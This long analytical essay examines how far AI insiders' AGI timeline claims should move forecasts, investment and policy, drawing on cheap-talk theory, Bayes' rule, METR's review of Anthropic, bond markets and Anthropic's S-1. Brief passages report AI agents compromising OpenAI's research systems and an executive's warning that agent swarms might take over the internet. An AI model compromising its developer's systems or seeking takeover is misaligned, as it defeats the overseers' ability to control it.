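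### The missing experiment

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment measuring how far people move their own AGI dates after seeing an expert's or executive's date, or any study of what happens on forecasting platforms when an interview comes out. The closest work is probably *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of people with a background in machine learning. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading, and the readings didn't change their views significantly. But the readings consisted of arguments and evidence, which may affect people differently from a famous person's date, and the survey's five-point scale can miss small changes.

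One of Clarke's readers suggested a more direct test. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and ask again, varying whether the other person was an expert. With a few more groups, the same design could separate anchoring from deference and learning. Researchers would first ask everyone for an AGI date, then randomly assign each person to see one of the following.

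| What the group sees | What its change in date measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary wavering |
| "2029", with a note that a computer picked the year at random | Anchoring |
| "2029", as Hassabis's forecast, without his reasons | Anchoring and deference |
| Hassabis's reasons, without his name or a date | Learning |

The difference between the second and third groups would show how much people defer to Hassabis. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any of the effects last.

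To test whether real interviews shift forecasts, researchers could list every interview from the past two years in which a prominent guest gave an AGI date. They would make the list before looking at any forecasts, to avoid picking the dramatic cases. For each interview, they would compare a forecaster's last entry from the week before with the same person's first entry from the week after. The date Metaculus displays wouldn't be good enough, because it weights recent forecasts so heavily that it can jump when different people take part. If interviews influence forecasters, their dates should move earlier after an optimistic guest and later after a pessimistic one.

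Model releases would still be a problem, since company heads give many of their interviews around a launch. Researchers could drop every interview within a week of a major release, but they might lose most of the important ones. They could also check forecasts on other questions, because a new model should change forecasts of test scores as well as AGI dates, whereas an interview only about AGI should mostly affect the AGI dates. This would help, though few long interviews stay on one subject.

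A better solution is to randomise who listens. In the week of an interview, researchers could pay a random half of a forecasting panel to listen to it and pay the other half to listen to something unrelated. Both halves would hear about the new model, so only the interview could explain a systematic difference between them. Some people would ignore the instructions, but researchers could correct for that by dividing the difference in forecasts by the difference in listening. Suppose 80% of the first half and 20% of the second half hear the interview, and their average dates move five months and two months earlier, respectively. Hearing the interview then moved people's dates about five months earlier (3 ÷ 0.6).

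Such a study is feasible. If people's dates typically change by about a year either way over the period, the study would need around 250 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-month difference between the halves. LEAP has enough members of the public (1,400) but too few experts (about 300). The result would apply only to that interview, so the researchers would have to repeat the study with other guests.

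### How platforms limit copying

Forecasting platforms have reason to care about social influence even without such a study. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports an experiment with more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions, in which seeing other people's answers sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate. Metaculus hides the community forecast on many new questions for a while so the first forecasters can't copy it. This does little for the AGI questions, because their community forecasts have been visible for years and Metaculus can't stop forecasters from hearing timeline claims on podcasts.

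Scoring people for accuracy doesn't stop them from copying. By the formula that Lorenz and colleagues use, a group's average forecast has a smaller squared error than its members do on average. Someone who copies that average will therefore tend to outscore the typical person who forecasts independently, while adding no information. Prediction markets handle this better because, although they have to show the price, a trader who believes the price is right can't expect to make money by trading at it.

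Sarma and colleagues discuss the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, participants can't defer to the most famous person in the group, although the numbers in the summary may still act as anchors. Repeated panels like LEAP make copying easier to detect but don't prevent it. Forecasters can keep a similar record by writing down their predicted date before they listen to an interview and noting afterwards any argument that led them to change it.

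## How much should an insider's claim change a forecast?

A forecaster who writes down a date before every interview still has to decide how far to move it afterwards. A guest who works at an AI company may know something the forecaster doesn't, but they also gain when the public expects AGI soon, because that expectation attracts attention, investors and recruits.

METR has had an unusually close look at what insiders can see. It spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, thinks one of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most of the staff, because employees can be using a model before the public hears of it. If insiders are six months ahead and the length of task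 AI can handle doubles every four months, they are using AI that can handle tasks almost three times as long as public models can. Their early access helps a lot with forecasting next year but very little with forecasting 2040.

Insiders can also disagree about what they see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the company's faster progress came from AI.

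People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is building it. Because of this self-selection, the company's staff would tend to give early dates even if nobody exaggerated and nothing they saw at work had changed their minds.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different, the listener can believe only vague claims. The more their interests differ, the vaguer those claims have to be.

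Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. An executive knows the date and wants investors to expect AGI two years earlier than it will arrive. If investors believed exact dates, an executive who knew AGI was ten years away would say eight. Investors would learn to add two years, so the executive would say six, and so on, until exact dates soon became useless to investors.

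Two broad messages can still be credible. Suppose "soon" means within 14 years and "late" means 14 to 20 years. Investors plan for the midpoint of the range they hear, which is 7 years for "soon" and 17 for "late". If AGI is 14 years away, the executive wants investors to plan for 12, which is five years from both 7 and 17, so the two messages are equally attractive. The executive prefers "soon" if AGI is any nearer and "late" if it is any further away, so telling the truth is the best choice in both cases.

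The boundary follows from a rule in Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides from MIT. For two messages it is

half the range + 2 × the bias = 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 years.

With a bias of five years, the boundary between "soon" and "late" reaches 20 years, so "soon" covers every possible date and conveys no information. With a bias of two years, "soon" rules out only the last six years and "late" rules out the first 14, so a biased speaker's claim is much more informative when it goes against the bias.

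Some speakers, such as a founder seeking investment, want the same reaction whatever the truth is. In this model, their claims about whether AGI is close are worthless, but their comparisons can still be credible. Wolitzky's example is a seller with two products who doesn't care which one the buyer takes, and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Similarly, an executive who would always call AGI close might be a good source on whether AI will master law before robotics, unless the company sells AI for one of those fields.

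In the model, speakers face no penalty for lying, and listeners know exactly how biased the speaker is. In practice, a failed prediction can embarrass an executive, which makes executives' dates somewhat more informative than in the model. But listeners have to guess at the bias.

### How often would they say it anyway?

A listener can put that guess into Bayes' rule. Suppose the listener gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and then hears an insider say that it will. If AGI really is that close, the insider would say so with a probability of 0.9. If it isn't, the insider would still say so with a probability of 0.6. The listener's new probability is

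(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

If the insider would make the claim with a probability of only 0.2 when it is false, the forecast should be about 53%. The claim is the same in both cases, and the forecasts differ only because of how often the insider would make it if it were false. The table also shows what the listener should conclude if the insider could have made the claim but didn't.

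| Chance of the claim if AGI is not that close | Listener's probability after the claim | Listener's probability if the insider doesn't make it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 3% |

A habitual promoter's claim that AGI is near should barely change a listener's forecast, but it is significant evidence when the same person passes up a chance to make that claim.

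A sincere claim can still be weak evidence. Suppose an insider sincerely reports what the evidence inside the company suggests, and that evidence looks promising 70% of the time when AGI is within three years and 40% of the time when it isn't. A listener who thought AGI within three years was 20% likely should raise that to only about 30% after hearing the insider predict it. An insider who joined the company because AGI seemed close may be sincere but no more informative than a salesman.

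The listener should also count each claim only once. Someone who already knows Dario Amodei's view learns little from hearing it on another podcast, unless he has changed his date. If five insiders with independent opinions each made the first claim in the table's middle row, a forecast of 20% would rise to about 65%, but colleagues' opinions are rarely independent.

### Putting something at stake

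A bet makes a false claim more expensive. In 2024 Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. jessicata judged the prediction false, and in 2025 Taelin was predicting that AGI would more likely than not come in 2026. His offer didn't make him right, but it is some evidence that he meant what he said, even though an offer costs nothing until someone accepts it.

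A bet's odds matter as much as its stake. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal at a cost of at most $100,000 per paper. The odds were 3:1 in Besiroglu's favour. If he wins three dollars for each dollar he risks, he should take the bet as long as he thinks the chance is above 25%, so taking it doesn't show that he thinks the outcome is likely. And no private bet is large enough to outweigh the incentive to predict an early date for someone whose company might raise billions of dollars by doing so.

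Speakers can stake their reputation on a prediction that listeners can check soon. Ryan Greenblatt predicted in 2025 that the length of task AI could complete on METR's tests would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. Listeners could check the doubling time before then. By spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were estimating it at 4 to 4.5 months, according to the AI Futures Project, so Greenblatt's 170 days already looked too slow. A prediction like this is useful only if it would probably turn out wrong when AGI is far off. "Our next model will be better" doesn't meet that test, because it would come true whether AGI is near or far off.

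Statements that seem to go against the speaker's interest are hard to judge because they can also serve it. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Amodei also called for a slowdown in September 2026. Rules and delays would cost OpenAI and Anthropic money. But warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that might put a small competitor out of business.

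Actions are better evidence than claims, though companies can limit how much those actions slow their research. In summer 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after AI agents compromised its research systems. In August it restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for that kind of work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI clearly took Astra's abilities seriously, but the restrictions reduced its research less than the 59% figure suggests.

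### Measurements from inside

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its agents do research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

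OpenAI's results are more informative than a remark that AI research is "speeding up", partly because they include unflattering ones. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) adds that researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

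OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegated only those two kinds of task, and monitoring went from 20% of the work to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Someone who wants to use the doubling from 23% to 46% as evidence for an earlier AGI date needs to know how much of it came from better delegation, which can't be determined from OpenAI's figures.

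Outsiders can at least argue about a published number. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and they can identify which assumption they reject.

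An insider's number is weaker evidence when it comes without a method. When Anthropic appeared to say that its Mythos model made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded that the claim, if true, would radically shorten its author's timelines. But he couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by it, and almost nothing was public about the survey behind it. By October 2026, Brinsa reports, staff estimates in informal Slack polls had grown to about 12 times, while METR thought the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. People can feel far more productive while their experiments still wait for computing power.

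Another useful check is to compare what a company says in public with what it says in private, and Brinsa describes a rare opportunity to do this. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a confidential version, which gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic thought it had more likely overestimated the speed-up than underestimated it, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

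The public wording was less dramatic than the private wording, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. This may be because faster automation also raises safety concerns. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company may want to sound fast to investors and slow to regulators, so a listener should consider which audience a claim was for.

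An outside evaluator with inside access can avoid some of these problems. METR showed some independence in May, when it agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe, but found the company's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Such checks can also influence outside forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's November assessment of Anthropic moved "many towards shorter timelines", though he doesn't say how many.

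Readers still have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The evidence they can see is less firm than the headline "twice as fast". Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

### Are early dates only marketing?

Early dates aren't only a sales technique, because several people with nothing to sell hold them too. jessicata's collection of 2025 predictions includes ones from David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who thought "real AI" was about five years away, and Andrew Critch, who works outside the leading companies and gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, thinks the companies' timelines have almost nothing to do with what will happen, but he still doubts that AGI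 will take much longer than the 2030s.

Outsiders have interests too, since safety organisations need donors and alarming forecasts attract readers. Still, Kokotajlo risked a large amount of OpenAI equity so that he could criticise the company, which is hard to explain as marketing.

In autumn 2025, Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI as early as the company officially forecast. Colleagues with later dates gain less from publicity than a chief executive does, so their dates are probably less distorted. The disagreement also suggests that nothing inside the companies makes the date obvious, which is a reason not to change a forecast very much when one insider sounds certain.

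### Recording a claim

Much of this reasoning depends on details that people forget within weeks of an interview, so the template below keeps them together. The example is a remark that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made in 2025 and that jessicata filed under 2028.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | The whole passage, including hedges | Key phrases: "near guaranteed at this point", about models "capable of automating any white-collar job" by 2027 or 2028, then "near guaranteed end of decade" |
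| Date | The day of the recording | 2025; day missing |
| Link and timestamp | Where to hear the remark in context | Missing |
| Milestone | What has to happen, and what the speaker left open | AI able to do any white-collar job, whether or not employers use it; cost and reliability unstated |
| Probability | The speaker's number, or their words and a marked guess | "Near guaranteed" for both dates; perhaps 90% or more |
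| Conditions | Anything the date depends on | Unclear; he mentions a need to "pull in the feedback loops with the real world" |
| Speaker's interests | Employer, investments, and the audience | Works for a company that sells AI for office work |
| Later revisions | New dates, with reasons if given | Missing |

The probability row is the hardest to fill in. Douglas was probably less sure of 2028 than of the end of the decade, since he described such models as near guaranteed by the later date. The quotation also omits some words just before the remark about feedback loops, so without the recording, nobody can tell whether he was stating a condition for his forecast or giving advice about what to do if it came true.

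## Do timeline claims move investment and research funding?

Investors and research funders must commit money before anyone knows whether an insider's claim was right. Their decisions also leave records, such as grants, share prices and company accounts. In one of the most famous cases, AI researchers in Britain lost much of their public funding in the early 1970s, after two decades of bold predictions.

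### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, the main funder of science at British universities, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. According to the AI pioneer John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding on funding requests. Lighthill had no background in the field. He describes his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973), as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

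Lighthill's report quoted letters in which respected scientists told him that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. He contrasted these hopes with what the field had delivered. According to the Royal Society (2025), he thought that factory automation had brought real gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research. The Science Research Council then cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

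Researchers may have lost their funding for reasons other than promising too much. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Given that view, he would probably have disliked abstract AI research even if nobody had predicted a date. Agar also found that the council had steered Lighthill towards the kind of report it expected, and the Royal Society says the council was worried about costs. If the council already wanted to spend less, the failed predictions may have been more a justification for the cuts than their cause.

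American AI laboratories had money trouble in the 1970s too, partly because a 1969 law had restricted the Defense Department to research with direct military use. Missed predictions probably made the cuts easier to defend in both countries. To show that they also helped cause the cuts, a historian would need to find out whether equally impractical fields kept their funding when their researchers had made more modest predictions.

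### How a promise attracts money

Sociologists of technology have a more general account of promises and funding, called the sociology of expectations. In Harro van Lente's version from the 1990s, a researcher promises a technology, and a sponsor accepts the promise and sets targets the researcher has to meet. Rivals notice the money and start similar projects so they don't fall behind. This activity makes the original promise look more credible, which attracts more money.

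In theory, a timeline claim can help bring about what it predicts. If investors believe that AGI is three years away and pay for enough chips, it may arrive sooner than it otherwise would. This effect is hard to test because when investment and then the technology follow a claim, the claim may have attracted the money, or the speaker may have correctly predicted both.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies the theory to AGI in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. "Deep hype" refers to promises so sweeping and distant that people can't yet check them, which keeps investors interested for longer than ordinary excitement about a product would.

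Belsunces Gonçalves draws on public statements, company documents and reported deals, quoting AGI dates from Shane Legg, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and noting that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 although nobody agreed on what AGI was. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but this link between the dates and the money is interpretation. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical, and doesn't compare the dates of the statements with those of funding rounds or ask investors why they invested.

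Comparing the dates of forecast changes and funding rounds might not support the claim that AI leaders time one to the other. Hassabis moved his AGI date from about 2029 to 2033 and back in less than two years, although Google funds his laboratory and he had no funding rounds.

The paper also gets the order of two events wrong. It places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, but dates the letter to 22 March. The mistake is small, but order matters in an argument about cause and effect.

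A more basic disagreement is over whether AGI is possible. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If so, something other than the technology's prospects must explain the investment. But if AGI is possible within a decade or two, investors could be making a reasonable bet and would need no fiction to persuade them.

### What bond prices can reveal

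Interest rates are one way to measure what investors believe. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term rates should rise if people expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill them, because saving is less useful in both cases. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), they also found that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher inflation-adjusted long-term rates.

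A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a chance *p* that AI brings extreme abundance or extinction within *T* years, and that a dollar repaid after that would be worth almost nothing to the lender. The lender then values the repayment at only 1 − *p* of its usual value, so the yearly interest rate has to rise by about

−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*.

For a ten-year loan, a 50% chance adds 6.9 percentage points to the rate, a 20% chance adds 2.2 and a 5% chance adds 0.5. Long-term US government bonds paid around 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, so their buyers were not acting as if either outcome had a 50% chance of happening within ten years. They could still have expected AGI in that time if they thought it would change the economy more gradually.

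Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that these rates fell and stayed lower for weeks after AI companies released major models. Björkegren puts the combined effect of the 2023 and 2024 releases at 1.5 percentage points. In a standard economic model, this would mean that investors had come to expect slower growth, or had become less worried or hopeful about extreme outcomes, even though AGI forecasts were moving earlier at the time.

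The second reading is hard to believe. If it were the only explanation, investors would have had to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by three percentage points, so they would have had to start at 3% or more. A constant 3% a year amounts to a 26% chance over a decade, which is a lot for bond investors to have expected before most of these models existed.

The latest version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), covers 30 releases by four companies up to December 2025. It reports that the falls were concentrated around releases that counted as good news about the pace of AI progress, based on a crowd forecast. This would fit the idea that changes in expected timelines move markets.

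Björkegren's results don't fit it as well. He studied 47 releases, 24 of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and 23 of open ones, which anyone can download. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, long-term rates typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 for open ones. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero. Metaculus's AGI forecasts shifted in much the same way around both kinds of release, so a change in expected AGI dates can't by itself explain why rates moved in opposite directions. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that coincided with earlier AGI forecasts and those that coincided with later ones.

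Both studies assume that companies choose release dates independently of anything else that moves interest rates. But Björkegren's window lasts about six weeks, and the US Federal Reserve meets to set rates about that often, so most windows include one of its decisions. With only a few dozen releases, a few coincidences could affect the results.

Economists also disagree about what a fall in rates means. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether such a fall is bad news for AI optimists. The investment company PIMCO suggests that AI could lower rates by leading people to save more as a precaution and by improving the government's finances, even if it speeds up growth in the long run. A fall in rates could therefore reflect either high or low expectations of AI among investors.

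### When an executive speaks

These studies measure reactions to products, and isolating a reaction to a spoken claim would be harder still. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. The following Tuesday, the Nasdaq share index fell by about 1.5%, Nvidia by 3.5% and the software company Palantir by more than 9%, and some news reports linked the falls to his remark.

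But the remark had been public since the previous week. A widely shared report linked to MIT had also just claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve that Friday. The Nasdaq also falls by 1.5% in a day several times in most years. Altman was talking about share prices, not AGI dates, so even a clear reaction would be weak evidence that timeline claims move investment.

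A better study would take dozens of remarks about AGI dates, leave out any that came with a new product or financial results, and measure price changes in the minutes after each one.

### Money that follows customers

Customer demand is a simpler explanation for much of the recent investment in AI. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Its revenue for 2026 had reached $33.2 billion by the end of September, according to a CNBC article quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

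Anthropic's valuation grew more slowly than its sales. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion, about 37 times its annualised revenue of $5 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the valuation was $965 billion and the company expected annualised revenue to pass $50 billion within weeks. That valuation was about 19 times the expected revenue, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue even though many AGI forecasts had shifted to earlier dates during 2026.

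Paying 19 times revenue still requires optimism, though seemingly less than the technology writer John Gruber (2026) claims. In *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, he argues that the share sale makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to "godlike" superintelligence. If Anthropic eventually kept 30% of its revenue as profit, its $965 billion valuation would be about 64 times the profit on $50 billion of sales, but only 13 times the profit on $250 billion. An investor would need to expect sales to grow another fivefold, which doesn't require superintelligence, though it probably does require AI to take on much more work than it does now.

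Revenue explains much less about the early investors. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on computing for every dollar it earned. Amazon and Google still agreed that autumn to invest up to $6 billion between them, almost 150 times the company's revenue for the year. They were paying for a future business. In April 2023 TechCrunch had reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. The pitch is a documented case of a dated claim in a request for money, but it doesn't show that investors would have refused without the date. Amazon and Google also had a commercial reason to invest, because AI companies rent computers from them.

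Better models can also raise revenue and shorten timelines at the same time. When coding agents became useful in December 2025, programmers bought more of them and forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier. Someone who compared investment only with AGI forecasts could easily mistake the effect of better products for the effect of predictions.

News about sales seems to move valuations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's value, as implied by prediction markets, fell about 4% on news that its third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than the previous quarter's, a slowdown by its standards. He thinks the fall was that small only because traders already knew the company had had a difficult few months.

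虎嗅网 puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, or $53–66 billion a year. That is close to the roughly $68 billion the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments, which would be $80–100 billion a year over the same period and would require considerably more growth. Commitments of either size don't depend on AGI arriving by a particular date, but they would be dangerous for a company that expected demand for AI to stall.

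### What Anthropic tells investors in writing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed an S-1, the registration statement that American companies submit before selling shares to the public for the first time. Investors who buy those shares can sue the company over a false or misleading statement of fact in the filing, without proving that it meant to deceive them. This makes the filing useful to compare with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

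| Subject | The filing | Anthropic's leaders elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The company may not notice an acceleration "until after it has occurred" | In September, Amodei warned that an AI-led swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months |
| AI doing AI research | Models "increasingly perform our research" | In October, co-founder Jack Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity had begun |
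| Danger | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", without a probability | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% |

The quotations come from Carpenter's *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Nolan also gives Amodei's probability. Amodei's September warning appears in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Reports of Clark's claim differ slightly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports him as saying that the singularity has begun. 观察者网's *Anthropic，以“救世主”为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026) first says that it has arrived, then quotes him more cautiously as seeing convincing evidence that the process has started.

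The filing and the remarks don't contradict each other, but the remarks contain the numbers. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI could come as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The passages about speed that Ortutay and Carpenter quote give no date for powerful AI, and neither do Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing.

The lack of a date in the filing isn't much evidence that Amodei doubts his timeline. A careful lawyer would remove the date whether or not Amodei believed it, because a forecast adds legal risk and the law doesn't require one. Legal risk also shapes the filing's warnings. Companies list even remote dangers because investors have a weaker case if they were told in advance what might go wrong. But describing a danger too vividly also creates problems for a company. The State of AI argues that if Anthropic had used its own safety staff's terms, it would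 have given hostile lawyers a signed admission that its main product might be catastrophic.

Anthropic's business plan may reveal more than its warnings. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company intends to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company that tells shareholders this presumably expects it to happen while they still own shares. Anthropic also asks them to see their purchase as a chance to take part in something greater than a trade, 观察者网 reports, so even in a legal document the company makes the kind of appeal that sociologists of expectations describe.

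### Funders who publish their timelines

Charitable funders have been more open than investors about how timelines affect their decisions. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would make risks from advanced AI a priority, partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser published a review of old AI predictions the same year, so the organisation knew how badly earlier forecasters had done.

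In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities, including a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change them substantially, and said such a change would affect how it gave away its money. The fund collapsed with FTX that November. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest that also asked for the probability of AGI by 2043.

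These funders clearly acted on timelines, but they relied on written arguments and private advice more than on interviews. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers. Both later became among the most quoted people on AGI, but they were advising a major funder years before most podcast listeners had heard of them.

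Timelines affect which projects are worth funding as well as how much to spend. Suppose a funder can pay for safety research that is useful immediately, or for scholarships that do three times as much good but only after six years. Suppose too that the scholarships are worthless if AGI arrives first, and that the yearly chance of AGI is constant. If the median date is *m* years away, the scholarships are worth

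3 × 2^(−6/*m*)

times as much as the immediate research. The two are equal when *m* is about 3.8 years. A funder that simply adopted the Metaculus date would have chosen the scholarships in January 2026, when AGI was 7.8 years away, and the immediate research by late 2026, when it was 3.4 years away.

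## Do timeline claims shape public policy?

Governments also plan years ahead, and officials occasionally say publicly which AI date they have in mind. On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's long-term budget that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Campaigners later got the Commission to disclose its source for "next year", making this one of the few cases in which outsiders can trace a date from company heads to a political speech.

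Von der Leyen used the date to argue for a more flexible budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 and allocated 90% of it in advance, which left flexible funds worth less than 4%. She cited AI as one example of why this was too rigid, along with floods, heatwaves, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so she could have made the same proposal without mentioning AI.

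A confident date is also an odd argument for a flexible budget, because if the Commission knew that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, it could set money aside for that year. She gave a better reason in her next sentence, when she said that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

Von der Leyen gave no source for 2050, but it is not far from what surveys of researchers found at the time. The latest survey with published results put machines that beat people at every task in 2047, so if she had based her new date on a survey too, it might have moved little. "Approaching human reasoning" is a lower bar, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Still, much of her 24-year shift may have come from changing whom she listened to.

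### Three company heads

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a freedom of information request about the line. According to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025), the Commission eventually handed over the sources and quotations behind the line. They came from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. In January 2025, Amodei and Altman had given dates ranging from 2026 to the start of 2029, and "next year" matches only the earliest.

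The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, about a Commission response to a request for documents. At least one link in that response came from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission replied that its staff use AI every day, always with human oversight.

The disclosure is good evidence that the Commission relied on company heads to justify the claim, but slightly weaker evidence that they prompted it. If officials compiled the list of sources for the speech only after someone asked for it, von der Leyen's speechwriters may have got the date elsewhere.

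On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories, and a week later there were more than 200. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces part of the letter, in which the signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also asked the Commission to check such claims and seek impartial scientific evidence.

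The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. A spokesperson added that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

The first part of that reply is fair, because von der Leyen had said "approach", whereas MLex summarised her as claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning. But "we expect" followed by a year is a prediction, and she had described only one scenario.

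### Poor sourcing, decent forecast

The signatories were right about the sourcing. All three men run companies that sell AI or the chips it needs, and there is no sign that the Commission compared their dates with anyone else's. The Commission could have added a few words to the speech attributing the date to them and let the audience judge.

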